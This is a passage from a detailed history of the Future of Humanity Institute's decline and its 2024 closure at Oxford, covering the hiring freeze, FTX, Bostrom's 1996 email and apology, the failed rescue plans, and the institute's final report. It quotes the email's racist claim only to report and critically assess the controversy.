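In Ough's account, Bostrom objected to the letter's circulation but didn't address whether its criticisms were right. His estimate of the damage also implies that FHI had been making progress with the faculty by the summer of 2021. If so, the letter could have hurt, because anyone in the faculty who doubted that FHI could manage itself could now read much the same from a senior member of its own staff. The freeze was by then more than half a year old, so the letter may have prolonged it but can't have caused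 it. The faculty had also dealt with Bostrom for 16 years and can't have been very surprised to read that he neglected the relationship.

Cotton-Barratt told Ough in 2024 that he had hoped the letter would help FHI improve, and that he thought Bostrom had done "a great job building FHI". The Research Scholars Programme mostly came to a halt without Cotton-Barratt.

### Trajan House and FTX

During the pandemic FHI left its old offices in Littlegate House for Trajan House, on the outskirts of Oxford. It shared the building with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar nonprofits. Bostrom called the building "Corpsewatch Manor" because it overlooked a graveyard. FHI's rooms were not much bigger than the old ones, and cardboard boxes sat unopened for months. The senior researchers came in less often than before. The building had a nap room, but for bureaucratic reasons university employees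 weren't allowed to use it.

The move made intellectual sense, since many of the neighbours worked on the same problems and had taken some of their ideas from FHI. Ough suspects it did not help FHI's relations with the university. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told him that Oxford had "a weird beef" with effective altruism that seemed to come from personal grudges. The former employee was guessing at Oxford's motives from outside and had a stake in the movement's reputation. The Global Priorities Institute also had offices in Trajan House and could still hire, so working next to effective altruists evidently did not make an institute unacceptable to the faculty, though FHI had less goodwill to lose.

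For a while in 2022, effective altruism seemed as if it might have almost unlimited money. Sam Bankman-Fried, the billionaire founder of the crypto exchange FTX and a prominent supporter of the movement, planned to give large sums to longtermist causes. Ough writes that over the summer every other person at Trajan House, including FHI's staff, seemed to be travelling to and from the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was based. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined FHI in 2019, remembered the mood as "pretty buoyant". Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved.

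FTX collapsed in November 2022 (Ough mistakenly says October). Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the company filed for bankruptcy on the 11th. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The scandal damaged the reputation of effective altruism and of organisations close to it, including, according to Ough, FHI.

FHI's practical losses are less clear. Ough doesn't say that FHI received or expected any particular grant from Bankman-Fried. FHI would have needed the faculty's cooperation to accept such a grant and to hire anyone with it, and it was already struggling to spend what Open Philanthropy had given. Individual researchers might have left for new organisations that Bankman-Fried funded, which would have shrunk FHI further. The faculty imposed the freeze about two years before FTX failed, so the scandal can't have been the reason for it.

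By the end of 2022 FHI had lost its largest team, the head of its scholars programme and its most experienced administrator. Hammond told Ough that it felt as if the institute "was dying a slow death".

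## Bostrom's 1996 email, his apology and the university's investigation, 2023

In 1996 Bostrom was a 23-year-old graduate student at the London School of Economics who sometimes posted to the Extropians, an unmoderated mailing list. Many of its members were transhumanists, who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies and minds. During a discussion of offensive content and offensive ways of communicating, Bostrom sent the list an email in which he asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. The email became news in January 2023, more than two years after the freeze on FHI began.

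The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* (2023) reproduces the central passage. Bostrom wrote that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of thinking and speaking, and that a repugnant statement appealed to him all the more if it was logically correct. His example was "Blacks are more stupid than whites", which he said he liked and thought was true. He said most people would take him for a racist if he talked like that, although he did not dislike Black people or think it fair to treat them badly. He said he meant that they probably had a lower average IQ than humanity in general, and he allowed that he might be wrong about the facts. He used the slur to spell out the declaration of hatred that he said most people would hear instead.

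*Philosophy don apologises for racist email* (2023), in the student newspaper Cherwell, quotes more of the email's ending. Bostrom thought it "laudable" to get people used to "the offensiveness of truth", but warned that this might work badly outside the list and cause "some personal damage". The subject of the discussion explains why he picked a shocking example, and he attributed the slur to other people. But he gave the claim about intelligence as his own opinion, and apart from the brief caveat about the facts, he worried mainly about how other people would take it. In the passages the newspapers printed, he did not say what he thought caused the difference.

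Bostrom says he apologised on the list within 24 hours. He doesn't quote that apology, so it is unclear whether he took back the claim or only the slur.

### How the email came out

Émile Torres came across the email in 2022 while preparing a series for the news site Truthdig on longtermism's links with eugenics. Torres had been a longtermist until about 2019, then became a fierce critic of the movement. In the opening article, *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (2023), Torres recalls wondering whether the email was genuine and writing to everyone who had taken part in the discussion. One of them confirmed that Bostrom had written it. Torres also asked Sandberg, an acquaintance from conferences on existential risk, who replied that it was probably authentic and then apparently warned Bostrom.

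Bostrom gave his account in *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January 2023. He wrote that he had "caught wind" that somebody was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material, and that he feared critics would use the worst of it in smear campaigns. To pre-empt them, he published the passage himself, with the slur in full, and added an apology. Bostrom doesn't use Twitter, so Sandberg posted a link there for him. Ough also dates the tweet to 9 January, but another account dates it to 11 January, which fits better with the first public statements on 12 and 13 January.

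Torres had meant the email to be background in an article about other things, and argues that Bostrom's apology publicised it more than the article would have. Torres has an interest in saying so, but the claim is probably right, because the apology gave newspapers a signed confirmation that Bostrom wrote the email and a text to quote.

### What Bostrom took back and what he left open

Bostrom wrote that he completely repudiated the "disgusting" email, that his use of the slur was repulsive, and that the email did not accurately represent his views "then or now". "Then" is hard to reconcile with the email, in which he wrote that he thought the sentence was true. He didn't explain this, but he may have meant that the crude wording misrepresented a milder belief about average test scores, or he may have been showing off to the list.

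He then said he thought it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic healthcare leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in "skills and cognitive capacity". He added that he had given thousands of pounds to charities, including GiveDirectly, the Black Health Alliance and the Iodine Global Network. The last is closely related to his argument, because iodine deficiency early in life can harm a child's mental development.

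Bostrom wrote that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was not his area of expertise, that he had no particular interest in the question, and that he would leave the debate to people who knew more. The mainstream scientific view is that no good evidence supports a genetic explanation for the gaps in test scores between racial groups. Bostrom neither disputed nor endorsed this view. Because his answer came in an apology for having called Black people stupid, many readers took it as a refusal to withdraw the claim.

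Bostrom also wrote that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term, but that he favoured wide parental choice in genetic screening, including some uses that would count as enhancement. This puzzled many readers because the email was not about eugenics. Torres gives the likely explanation in a footnote. The Truthdig series was about eugenics, so Bostrom was apparently defending himself against an article that nobody had yet read.

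### Objections and defences

The Daily Beast immediately noted that Bostrom had not explicitly apologised for the substance of his remarks about IQ. In the EA Forum discussion *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* (2023), one commenter thought Bostrom might still hold these views to some degree and was mainly trying to limit the damage to himself. Another thought the apology did not seem sincere because Bostrom never explained why he had written the email or what had changed his mind.

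Sandberg's tweets made things worse. A close friend and colleague of Bostrom, he wrote that the email did not match the man he had known for 25 years. But he also wrote that changing cultural attitudes had made the email much more offensive. People who had been students in the 1990s replied that it would have been shockingly racist then too. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru thought the apology and Sandberg's tweets might be worse than the original email, because the two men had prepared them for the public.

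Bostrom's defenders mostly argued that if he was unsure whether genes play any role, he was right to be honest about it rather than pretend to be certain to protect his reputation. A Nigerian effective altruist living in Britain wrote that the affair had slightly raised their opinion of him for this reason. Someone else asked whether one man's sense of integrity was worth the harm to Black members of the movement and to its work.

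The post *Some brief, off-the-cuff sociological reflections on the Bostrom email* (2023) takes a position between these two. Its author is glad that Bostrom did not distort his beliefs under pressure, but also imagines a survey finding that effective altruists are uglier and more stupid than other people. The author argues that anyone who cared about them would report this result carefully, if at all, and would not announce that they liked the sentence stating it. The author would not want a person who talked like that to run an institute for the future of humanity, but does not judge the Bostrom of 2023 by an email from 1996.

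Bostrom could fairly refuse to profess a belief he did not hold, but honesty does less to justify the apology he wrote. If he knew of no good evidence for a genetic difference, he could have said so. He could also have truthfully said that he had been wrong at 23 to make a confident claim about a subject he had not studied. He could have left out embryo screening without being dishonest.

On 12 January the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), FHI's neighbour in Trajan House, condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" in a one-paragraph statement that began with the principle that all people count equally. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that this was not a core belief of effective altruism, that no organisation should claim to speak for the whole movement, and that nobody could tell whether CEA was condemning the email or the apology. Another forum member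 replied that counting people equally just means that one person's wellbeing matters as much as another's. Other users gave the two comments almost the same score, 177 and 187, so forum members were badly split over the statement.

Eight days later, CEA clarified that it had meant its statement as a response to the 1996 email, not as a condemnation of the apology, as many people had assumed. Its staff had drafted the paragraph as a quote for journalists, according to *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (Hashim, 2023). Shakeel Hashim, who had posted the statement, apologised for the lack of precision but was glad that CEA had spoken. By then the forum's moderators had opened a *Thread for discussing Bostrom's email and apology* (2023) and, for the first time, moved other posts on a subject off the default front page, because the argument was dominating the site.

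### Oxford's first response

The university told The Daily Beast that it and the faculty were investigating, and condemned "in the strongest terms possible" the views Bostrom had expressed. On 13 January the faculty published its own statement, which Cherwell reprinted. The Faculty Board wrote that it did not moderate its members' opinions but had no room for hate speech. It rejected the views that had come to light in a member's old email "and their recent apology", as well as the language in which he had first expressed them.

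The Board mentioned Bostrom's January 2023 apology, apparently because it thought the apology contained views it needed to reject. It did so four days after he published it, while the investigation was still going on. An employer can condemn an email that its author admits writing and still investigate fairly what should follow, but Bostrom's supporters had some reason to wonder how open-minded the faculty was.

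The faculty also had a duty to people outside FHI. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a Black classics student who was studying philosophy, told Cherwell she was terrified that someone who could have taught her "would casually suggest that my race makes me less intelligent". She felt the faculty was protecting Bostrom more than its Black students. Joyce Ekakoro, a philosophy, politics and economics student, felt "uttermost disgust" and hoped the university would act.

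The faculty's chair, by then no longer Timpson, sent the Board's statement to all philosophy students, told them where to find support and planned a meeting on racial equity. According to Wikipedia's article *Nick Bostrom*, she wrote that Bostrom's email had left her "appalled and upset". FHI's researchers had no teaching duties, so the faculty had to reassure undergraduates, and it already thought FHI caused it too much trouble.

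### Torres's case against longtermism

Torres read the email as evidence about longtermism as well as about Bostrom. In the Truthdig article, Torres called the movement "eugenics on steroids" and discussed the email alongside Bostrom's later work. In a 2002 paper that helped found the study of existential risk, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the possible dangers. He wrote that if less intellectually gifted people kept having more children, humanity might evolve into a less brainy but more fertile species. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* (2023) also drew attention to this idea.

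Torres also points to a 2017 book chapter in which Bostrom and Sandberg repeated the claim that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies. They cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which reports that nonwhite people had lower test scores and more children on average. Torres's other example is a 2014 paper by Bostrom on selecting embryos for intelligence, which estimated that ten rounds of selection might raise IQ by up to 130 points.

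It was reasonable to reread these works after the email came out. They show a lasting interest in intelligence and heredity, but they are much weaker evidence of racism. In the 2002 passage that Torres quotes, Bostrom does not mention race. He writes that the correlation holds "in some places", and Torres infers a racial meaning from the fertility rates of the time. Bostrom also thought the danger slight, because human genetic evolution is so slow that other developments will have made the issue moot. Torres doesn't quote that passage, but Wikipedia does. Torres also claims that Bostrom's email expressed the view that Black people are less intelligent for genetic reasons, but the published passages contain no such explanation.

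It is even harder to use Bostrom's email as an argument against longtermism. The email is good evidence of what he believed at 23, but a poor guide to the merits of a moral theory that he and others developed later. A person can be a longtermist without holding any view about race or IQ. Torres tries to connect the two with a long list of remarks by other writers and of their links to one another. Some of these remarks are ugly, but the list includes the philosopher Peter Singer, who by Torres's own account now seems to think longtermism could be dangerous. Torres also concedes that some longtermists do not share these attitudes.

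The argument could still hurt FHI even if it was unsound, because Torres had turned an embarrassment for the director into an accusation against the field that FHI had helped create. A follow-up article in Truthdig, *Longtermism and Eugenics*, again started from the email.

### The call for a new director

By March 2023 some effective altruists were arguing more about whether Bostrom should run FHI than about what he believed. *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI* (2023), an anonymous post, blamed the freeze on unresolved administrative problems. The author praised Bostrom's research and wanted him to keep his professorship and become a senior research fellow at FHI. But the author argued that he had been a poor director for years, and that a director who published such an apology, apparently without asking anyone to check it, could not repair FHI's relations with the people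 it depended on.

The faculty was already unhappy with FHI, and the post's author predicted that the freeze would last as long as Bostrom stayed. The author cited the case of Noah Carl, a researcher whom a Cambridge college dismissed in 2019 after investigating his work on race and intelligence. The cases are only loosely similar, because Carl was dismissed over his research, while Bostrom was in trouble over an email he wrote as a student.

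The evidence about staff was stronger. Jonas Sandbrink, the last full-time researcher in FHI's biosecurity group, had recently resigned and complained of Bostrom's "upsetting behaviour and careless attitude" towards social justice and basic decency. FHI's website no longer listed anyone under research support. The email can't explain all these losses, because FHI had been losing people since the freeze began and Singh had left seven months before the apology. But Sandbrink gave Bostrom's conduct as a reason for leaving, at a time when FHI could hardly replace anyone.

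The author had little information about funders. Moskovitz had tweeted that people should handle dangerous claims with great care, and the author guessed that Open Philanthropy had raised the matter with FHI, saying they "would be amazed" if it had not. The post does not name any grant that FHI lost.

The author based the argument about collaborators on public criticism. The acting director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge was "profoundly disappointed" that Bostrom had not clearly disavowed race science. Peter Wildeford, co-leader of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, had criticised the apology in a personal capacity. The author also counted CEA's statement, although Hashim had explained in January that it concerned the 1996 email. None of these critics had announced that they would stop working with FHI, but they would have had to think harder about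 appearing with its director.

Habryka wrote the longest reply to *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*. He thought FHI was valuable because it was willing to pursue strange or taboo questions honestly, and that Bostrom was the main reason it could. He agreed that Bostrom had let the institute grow too large and was not especially good at university politics. But if FHI could no longer work within Oxford, Habryka wanted Bostrom to close it in an orderly way and start something more independent, because a successor might turn it into another institution that mainly produced prestige. He also saw promise in Ó hÉigeartaigh's suggestion to find a co-director to run FHI alongside Bostrom.

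Others answered that Habryka was defending the FHI of ten years earlier. Most of the researchers he praised had left, and the paper he singled out was about a decade old. One commenter thought two years of a hiring freeze was long enough to conclude that Bostrom could not end it. The same commenter cited the Global Priorities Institute as proof that such work could survive at Oxford. Someone objected that the comparison might be unfair because FHI's research was stranger and more controversial. The reply was that Oxford had supported much the same research for years.

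A former employee who had worked at FHI for two years backed the call for Bostrom to go, using their own name even though they had benefited from his hiring them. They thought his failure to have the apology vetted was almost disqualifying in itself, and they knew nobody who believed he added value as a manager. Several people complained that the post's author had unfairly accused Bostrom of having "reused" the slur when he had quoted his old email. One of them added that the post would be nearly as strong without the accusation.

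Despite the tone of the argument between Habryka and his opponents, both sides valued Bostrom as a thinker and doubted that he could manage a large institute inside a university. A co-director might have satisfied most of them, but nobody on the forum could appoint one, and Bostrom couldn't either for much of that year.

### The suspension and the finding

Ough reports that the university suspended Bostrom during the investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do anything related to FHI. Ough does not say when the suspension began. The March post mentions the investigation but not a suspension, and it reads as though Bostrom was still in charge, so either the suspension began later or few people outside FHI knew about it.

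Employers often suspend staff and restrict contact during an inquiry, partly to protect witnesses, and doing so does not necessarily imply guilt. These measures had an unusually large effect at FHI. Staff could see that the institute was in danger and wanted the university to explain their situation. According to Ough's sources, the university refused to talk to them because FHI's future was a matter for its director. Bostrom, the director, could not discuss it with them, and a former colleague described him as "an extreme stickler for rules".

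This account comes from former FHI staff, who had good reason to resent what happened, and Oxford has not given its version. Ough mentions no acting director. If the university did not appoint one, it left FHI without anyone who could speak for it while its survival was in doubt. FHI was partly responsible too. Cotton-Barratt and Singh had left, and Bostrom had not prepared a deputy whom the faculty knew and could deal with in his absence.

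The investigation ended on 10 August 2023, seven months after the apology. Bostrom later added an extract from the outcome to the foot of his document. The investigators wrote that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that they considered his apology sincere. They also noted that he had acknowledged the distress he caused, and praised him for beginning "a journey of deep and meaningful reflection". Torres had formed the opposite impression in January, partly from a line on Bostrom's website about distractions that buzz around our ears like "bloodthirsty mosquitos". Torres took the mosquitoes to be Bostrom's critics, though Bostrom does not say so. The investigators' judgement of his sincerity deserves more weight because they had months to question him, while Torres had only his public writing.

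The vindication was narrow. In the published extract, the investigators do not endorse the email or the apology's treatment of genetics, and they do not discuss whether Bostrom was a good director. Even a sincere apology can be badly judged, and an FHI alumnus told Ough that this one was "insensitive" and that the whole controversy had further damaged the institute's reputation. Bostrom says the university later told him that the email had nothing to do with its decision to close FHI.

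Oxford does not appear to have published the outcome. Bostrom chose the extract, which has a gap in the middle, and Ough quotes a shorter version of it. According to a passage from The Guardian in Wikipedia's article on Bostrom, Oxford accepted that he was not a racist, but the passage may be based on the same extract. Oxford's silence is not suspicious, because universities usually keep personnel matters confidential. It has not disputed the quotation, which has been on Bostrom's website for years. Bostrom returned to his official duties after the ruling, which Oxford would hardly have allowed if its investigators had reached the opposite conclusion.

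## The failed rescue plans and the closure, 2022–April 2024

When Bostrom returned to his duties in August 2023, people had been trying to save FHI since at least 2022. Its staff had anticipated the danger. A veteran of the institute told Ough that in 2019 staff listed things that might destroy FHI in a shared document and voted on them. Many suggested some form of trouble with the administration, including a hiring freeze. Another suggestion was that too much of FHI's research stayed in private documents and had little effect on the world. It got ten votes, and the most popular suggestion got 15. The veteran thinks the list itself also stayed in a private document and had little effect.

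The document isn't public, and the veteran described it years later. But if the account is right, FHI's staff were worried about a freeze roughly a year before the faculty imposed one. Ough mentions no plan that came out of the exercise.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had gone to Cambridge years earlier, wrote that he was working with Oxford to find solutions as late as 2022. He doesn't say whom he dealt with or what they considered. The review that a commenter described in *FHI has shut down yesterday* also considered options for FHI, so some people at Oxford were apparently still willing to discuss its future in 2022. This makes it less likely that the freeze was the first step of a settled plan to close the institute.

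### Four ways out

Ough reports that FHI's senior staff considered four plans: putting a chief executive in charge of management, moving into one of Oxford's colleges, transferring to the physics department, or leaving the university. He doesn't date the plans or say who proposed them, and he explains the failure of only the last two. The obstacles to the first two have to be inferred from how FHI and Oxford worked.

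Under the first plan, Bostrom would have stayed on as director of research while a chief executive ran the institute. This would have been the smallest change, since FHI would have stayed in the faculty under the same rules. It would have dealt with Cotton-Barratt's complaint that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. A chief executive could have met the faculty's administrators every month, as Ó hÉigeartaigh once did, and might have spoken for FHI while Bostrom was suspended. FHI would have had a better negotiator, but it would have gained no formal power because grants and appointments would still have gone through the faculty's office.

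The freeze was an obvious obstacle. A chief executive from outside would have needed a university post, which the faculty would have had to approve, and by mid-2022 FHI had no experienced administrator left to promote. Bostrom may have been another obstacle. The anonymous author who called for him to step down in March 2023 claimed that he had gone through five to ten administrators in a decade because he micromanaged them. The author was arguing for his removal and did not name the administrators, but Cotton-Barratt also thought that Bostrom delegated badly. A chief executive would have helped little if Bostrom had kept fighting the faculty over small things.

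A college could have given FHI more freedom. Most Oxford colleges govern themselves and have their own money and employees. If one had agreed to employ FHI's researchers and hold its grants, the institute could have kept its connection with Oxford and stopped depending on the faculty for every appointment. Some of its researchers already had ties to colleges. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg thanks his students at Reuben College for their support after the closure.

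Ough doesn't name any college that FHI approached, or say whether one made an offer. A college would have had to want an institute whose own faculty was trying to restrain it, and after January 2023 it would also have had to defend the choice to students who had read about Bostrom's email. Colleges mainly house and teach students, so few would have had much experience of running a research group as large as FHI had been, or much reason to gain that experience.

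### The transfer to physics

The talks with physics seem to have gone further. Ough writes that FHI was "in discussions" about a transfer, but describes the college plan only as an idea that staff raised. Physics belongs to Oxford's Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences Division, so FHI would have left the Humanities Division as well as the faculty, and philosophy's officers would no longer have had a say over its posts. A large science department also regularly hires researchers on short contracts and handles big outside grants, the work that had overwhelmed the philosophy office.

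The match made some sense. Bostrom had a postgraduate degree in physics. Sandberg describes working with Ord and another colleague on the risk that particle accelerators might create something that could destroy the planet, and finding flaws in earlier safety analyses. He was also trying to work out the physical limits on what an advanced civilisation could achieve. But physicists would have had no more professional interest than philosophers in much of FHI's other work, such as its policy advice on pandemics. FHI would have had a better-equipped office, but it would still have had to explain its work to its hosts.

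FHI's staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged the transfer. Ough doesn't name the people who suspected this, and he cites no document or conversation in which anyone from the faculty tried to stop the move. He also doesn't say what the physics department thought of the plan. Its academics may have disliked the idea, or its administrators may have decided against it because of FHI's record.

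The faculty would also have had to take part in any transfer, because it employed FHI's staff and held its money. If the physics department asked what FHI was like to work with, an honest answer would probably have included missed procedures and a difficult director. That answer could have ended the talks without any sabotage by the faculty, though FHI's staff might not have seen much difference between the two.

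It isn't obvious why the faculty would have wanted to block the move, since if it found FHI such a burden, it should have been glad for someone else to take it. It may have wanted to keep FHI's grants or the credit for its research, which Oxford had entered under Philosophy in the REF. Relations may also have been bad enough for someone to act out of spite. But without evidence of what the faculty did, these motives are guesses, and the suspicion that it blocked the move adds little to the case against it.

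### Leaving Oxford

Of the rescue plans, independence would have changed the most. As a charity or company, FHI could have hired at its own speed, set its own salaries and accepted money without Oxford's approval. Its AI governance team had already become independent in 2021 and flourished.

According to Ough, staff were reluctant to leave because they valued their association with Oxford. The university's name had helped parliamentary committees and journalists take FHI's unusual ideas seriously. Outside the university, FHI would have found it harder to bring in doctoral students from other departments. Leaving would presumably also have required Open Philanthropy and Oxford to agree on what to do with any unspent grant money.

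Still, this was the only plan that did not require another part of Oxford to take FHI in or approve a post. The staff could have resigned and started again with a willing funder, though they would probably have had to give up FHI's name and some of its money. They had more to lose by leaving in 2019, when the institute was full of people and Oxford was still useful to it. By 2023 most of that had gone. Their reluctance is understandable, but on Ough's account it was their own choice, and the faculty cannot be blamed for it.

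Bostrom's suspension made all four plans harder. A college or department would have expected to negotiate with FHI's director, but for part of 2023 he could not discuss the institute even with his own colleagues. By the time the investigation cleared him of being a racist, FHI had only a few months left to find a new host.

### From non-renewal to closure

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff, according to the institute's closing notice. Sandberg writes that the faculty "announced" this in late 2023, so it may have made the decision earlier. Neither account includes a reason or the name of the person who told the staff.

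The decision made the end of FHI almost certain but did not settle the date. Bostrom told Ough he had imagined that the faculty would "let us bleed out", which suggests he expected people to leave one by one as their contracts expired. Before the closure became public, he was already describing FHI in the past tense on his website. He wrote that the institute had "basically served out its purpose" because there was now much broader support for its kind of work, and added in brackets that the faculty's bureaucracy had become increasingly stifling. Because he expected to lose the institute, Bostrom had a motive to decide that it had finished its job. But support for such work had in fact grown, which is one reason why closing FHI did less damage in 2024 than it would have done ten years earlier.

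In March 2024, a university IT worker interrupted Hammond at his desk in Trajan House, told him "FHI is closing down," and said he would have to give his computer back. Hammond told Ough that he wasn't even surprised to hear it from the IT worker, and that it seemed typical of how people were communicating and organising things by then. He and his colleagues left the building, and university staff forbade the other organisations there from using the empty room.

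It was a sad way to learn that the institute was closing, though the university may not have been entirely at fault. The faculty had announced months earlier that it would not renew the contracts, and someone at FHI may have known the closing date before Hammond. Bostrom, who would normally have told the staff, was working on a book in an Alpine chalet. Ough doesn't say when or how Bostrom heard. Bostrom told Ough that the end came as a relief, and went back to work after taking in the news.

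The closing date was probably fixed in advance. The Oxford Times dates Sandberg's final report to 12 April, and the report already gives 16 April as the day FHI closed, though he may have revised the text afterwards. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, he describes handing in his laptop as losing part of his "extended mind". He then had to send his new email address to thousands of contacts, and compares their replies to a premature obituary, "but much nicer". He thought FHI had closed before its time, but was glad it had not become an organisation that exists only to keep itself going.

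Ord organised what the staff now call FHI's wake, a trip to the Holly Bush pub. The remaining staff and some of the institute's friends came, and Ord gave the eulogy. According to Ough, he said that FHI had achieved a lot, had far outlasted its original three years of funding, and had left offspring that were alive and well. He also said that perhaps nothing would replace that particular kind of organisation, and that perhaps that was okay.

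Ord also called FHI's death "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. He had been there almost from the start and was speaking among friends, where he could easily have blamed the faculty alone. Ough doesn't report which causes Ord had in mind.

After the wake, Ord replaced FHI's website with the closing notice. Ough dates the new page to 16 April, so the wake must have taken place by then. The notice, which is the staff's own version of events, covers the freeze, the non-renewal and the closure in three sentences, and mentions neither Bostrom's email nor any mistake by FHI. Much of the rest describes the institute's achievements and how many other organisations now study the same questions.

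Several of the people who had been reluctant to leave Oxford soon worked outside the university. Sandberg kept his home in Oxford but took up more work at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. Bostrom began listing himself as principal researcher of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative and told Ough that he had had his "fill of academia". Ord first worked on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, but by 2025 he and at least one other former colleague had joined Forethought, a nonprofit based in Oxford but independent of the university.

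### What Oxford said

In one of two short statements about the closure, the university told Daily Nous that it had taken "the difficult decision" to close FHI, which it described as a research centre in the Faculty of Philosophy. It thanked the research team for an important contribution to the study of humanity's future and said that researchers elsewhere at Oxford were likely to continue working in the field. The other statement, in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, is nearly the same but omits the remark about other researchers.

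The Oxford Times received the other statement, which the university later sent to Ough. In it, the university attributed the closure to its regular review of "the best structures for conducting our academic research". It did not call the decision difficult or thank the researchers.

In the Daily Nous statement, the university praised FHI and its subject but gave no reason for closing it, though a difficult decision normally has arguments on both sides. The Oxford Times statement contains a partial reason, since a university might sensibly decide that a group of mostly non-philosophers didn't belong in a philosophy faculty. But the obvious remedy would then have been to move the group, as FHI had been trying to do. The university didn't explain why it found no other structure for research it considered important, or say whether it had considered the transfer to physics.

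Both statements also leave out the hiring freeze. The faculty had stopped most of the institute's hiring more than three years before the closure, but Oxford's version reads as if the university closed a working institute after a routine review.

### The reason Bostrom says he was given

Bostrom told Ough that the university gave another reason, which was that it lacked the "operational bandwidth", or administrative capacity, to manage FHI. The university's assurance that the email played no part was a reply to a question from him.

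Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted this account, but that is weak confirmation because the university has said so little about the closure. Bostrom also has an obvious interest in people believing that the email was irrelevant. But he probably would not have invented an explanation as dull as a lack of bandwidth, and it fits what Sandberg says about the faculty's limited capacity for hiring. Bostrom has been less neutral in public. He complained of "a pressure to conform" and "a death by bureaucracy" in a statement to The Guardian that the Oxford Times quotes.

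Oxford's limited administrative capacity explains the 2020 freeze better than the 2024 closure. By the end FHI had only a small group of researchers, who should have needed far less administration. The university may have been thinking of the FHI that Bostrom wanted to rebuild, with new grants and recruits. Or it may have meant that even a small FHI took more work than it was worth, which is a judgement about FHI's value as much as about Oxford's capacity.

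Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty and promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that Oxford designed the lab to replace FHI, but his only evidence is the similar description and the timing. The lab had entirely new staff and a stronger interest in classical philosophy than FHI. Its creation makes it unlikely that the faculty had no capacity for a new centre, but a new lab on good terms with its hosts could have been much easier to run than FHI.

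### Who made the decision

The sources agree that the faculty stopped renewing the contracts, but they don't establish who then closed the institute. The Oxford Times reported that the faculty shut it down, while the Daily Nous statement attributes the decision to "Oxford University". In the statement about research structures, the university referred to its "governance processes" without naming a board or an official. Perhaps the faculty recommended the closure and the Humanities Division or the central administration approved it. This would fit Oxford's rules, but nobody involved has confirmed it.

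No minutes of the decision seem to be public, nor does any reply to a freedom of information request about it. No faculty member outside FHI appears to have explained the decision under their own name. The closest thing to a later comment from the faculty came from an anonymous academic "with links to" it, who compared FHI to the SAS, the British special forces, and told Ough that paperwork had killed the institute. The academic didn't know whether to find this amusing or terrifying, and Ough doesn't say whether they had any part in the decision. The faculty board's minutes from late 2023 and the Humanities Board's from early 2024 would be most likely to show who proposed the closure and what reasons they gave.

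## What the institute's final report says went wrong

Oxford did not make its reasons public, but Sandberg gave FHI's side in the final report, which he deposited in the university's research archive on 12 April 2024, four days before the institute closed. The archive files the report under the Philosophy Faculty, which Sandberg blames in the text for suffocating FHI. It lists FHI as the publisher and the review status as "Reviewed (other)", which presumably means that someone other than a journal's referees checked the text. University archives routinely accept work by their staff, so the filing doesn't mean that Oxford agrees with the report.

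The report is 92 pages long. More than 30 of them survey FHI's research, and 25 at the end are mostly photographs. Sandberg covers the final years in two pages and FHI's failures in fewer than 200 words. Colleagues sent him material, and the text switches between "I" and "Anders Sandberg". He says the perspective is his own, so it is hard to tell which colleagues shared his criticisms. Bostrom contributed a statement about the operations staff but does not comment on the failures.

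### Two explanations

In his history of the institute, Sandberg describes the end as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He argues that FHI worked flexibly and fast, while the organisation around it had rigid rules and made decisions slowly. He supports this with the small grant that took 308 emails, then describes the freeze, the departures and the end of the contracts. He attributes no mistakes to FHI in this part of the history.

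Forty pages later, in a chapter on lessons, Sandberg admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how others at Oxford would take its messages, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. He never connects these admissions with the suffocation he describes earlier. The institute's closing notice covers the suffocation but none of the admissions. Its sentence about the freeze matches Sandberg's word for word, so the two are a single account.

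The two explanations can both be true. Every unit in the faculty had to follow its rules, but they were a greater burden on a unit that hired constantly, and a smaller one if the people enforcing them wanted to help. FHI needed far more of that help by 2019 than in 2006, and Sandberg admits it had not done enough to get it.

### What Sandberg admits

On politics, Sandberg writes that an institute inside a larger organisation has to align its incentives with its host's, and that both sides have to recognise this. FHI brought the faculty its largest donation and a case study for the REF, but evidently failed to convince the faculty's officers that these gains were worth the trouble.

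Bostrom's working habits made this harder. Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy*, his book's chapter on FHI, that Bostrom spends six months of the year with his wife and son. For the other six, he arrived at the office in the afternoon and worked into the small hours, partly to stay in touch with them in Montreal. Singh, who was at times his executive assistant, knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. A faculty administrator with ordinary office hours probably found him hard to reach too.

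A deputy could have done this work, as Ó hÉigeartaigh did for a few years. Sandberg calls him "our very capable administrator" and praises him for helping to start the Cambridge centre. But the report doesn't mention Ó hÉigeartaigh's monthly meetings with the faculty, which are the best example of how to avoid the failure it describes.

Sandberg's vaguest admission is that FHI "several times" made "serious missteps" in communicating with other parts of the university, and he gives no examples. Of the known episodes, the appeal to the vice-chancellor through Open Philanthropy fits best, and by the staff's own account it annoyed Oxford. Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter and Bostrom's misjudged apology fit less well, because the letter wasn't written for the faculty and the apology was addressed to the public. There may well have been other missteps that nobody has described.

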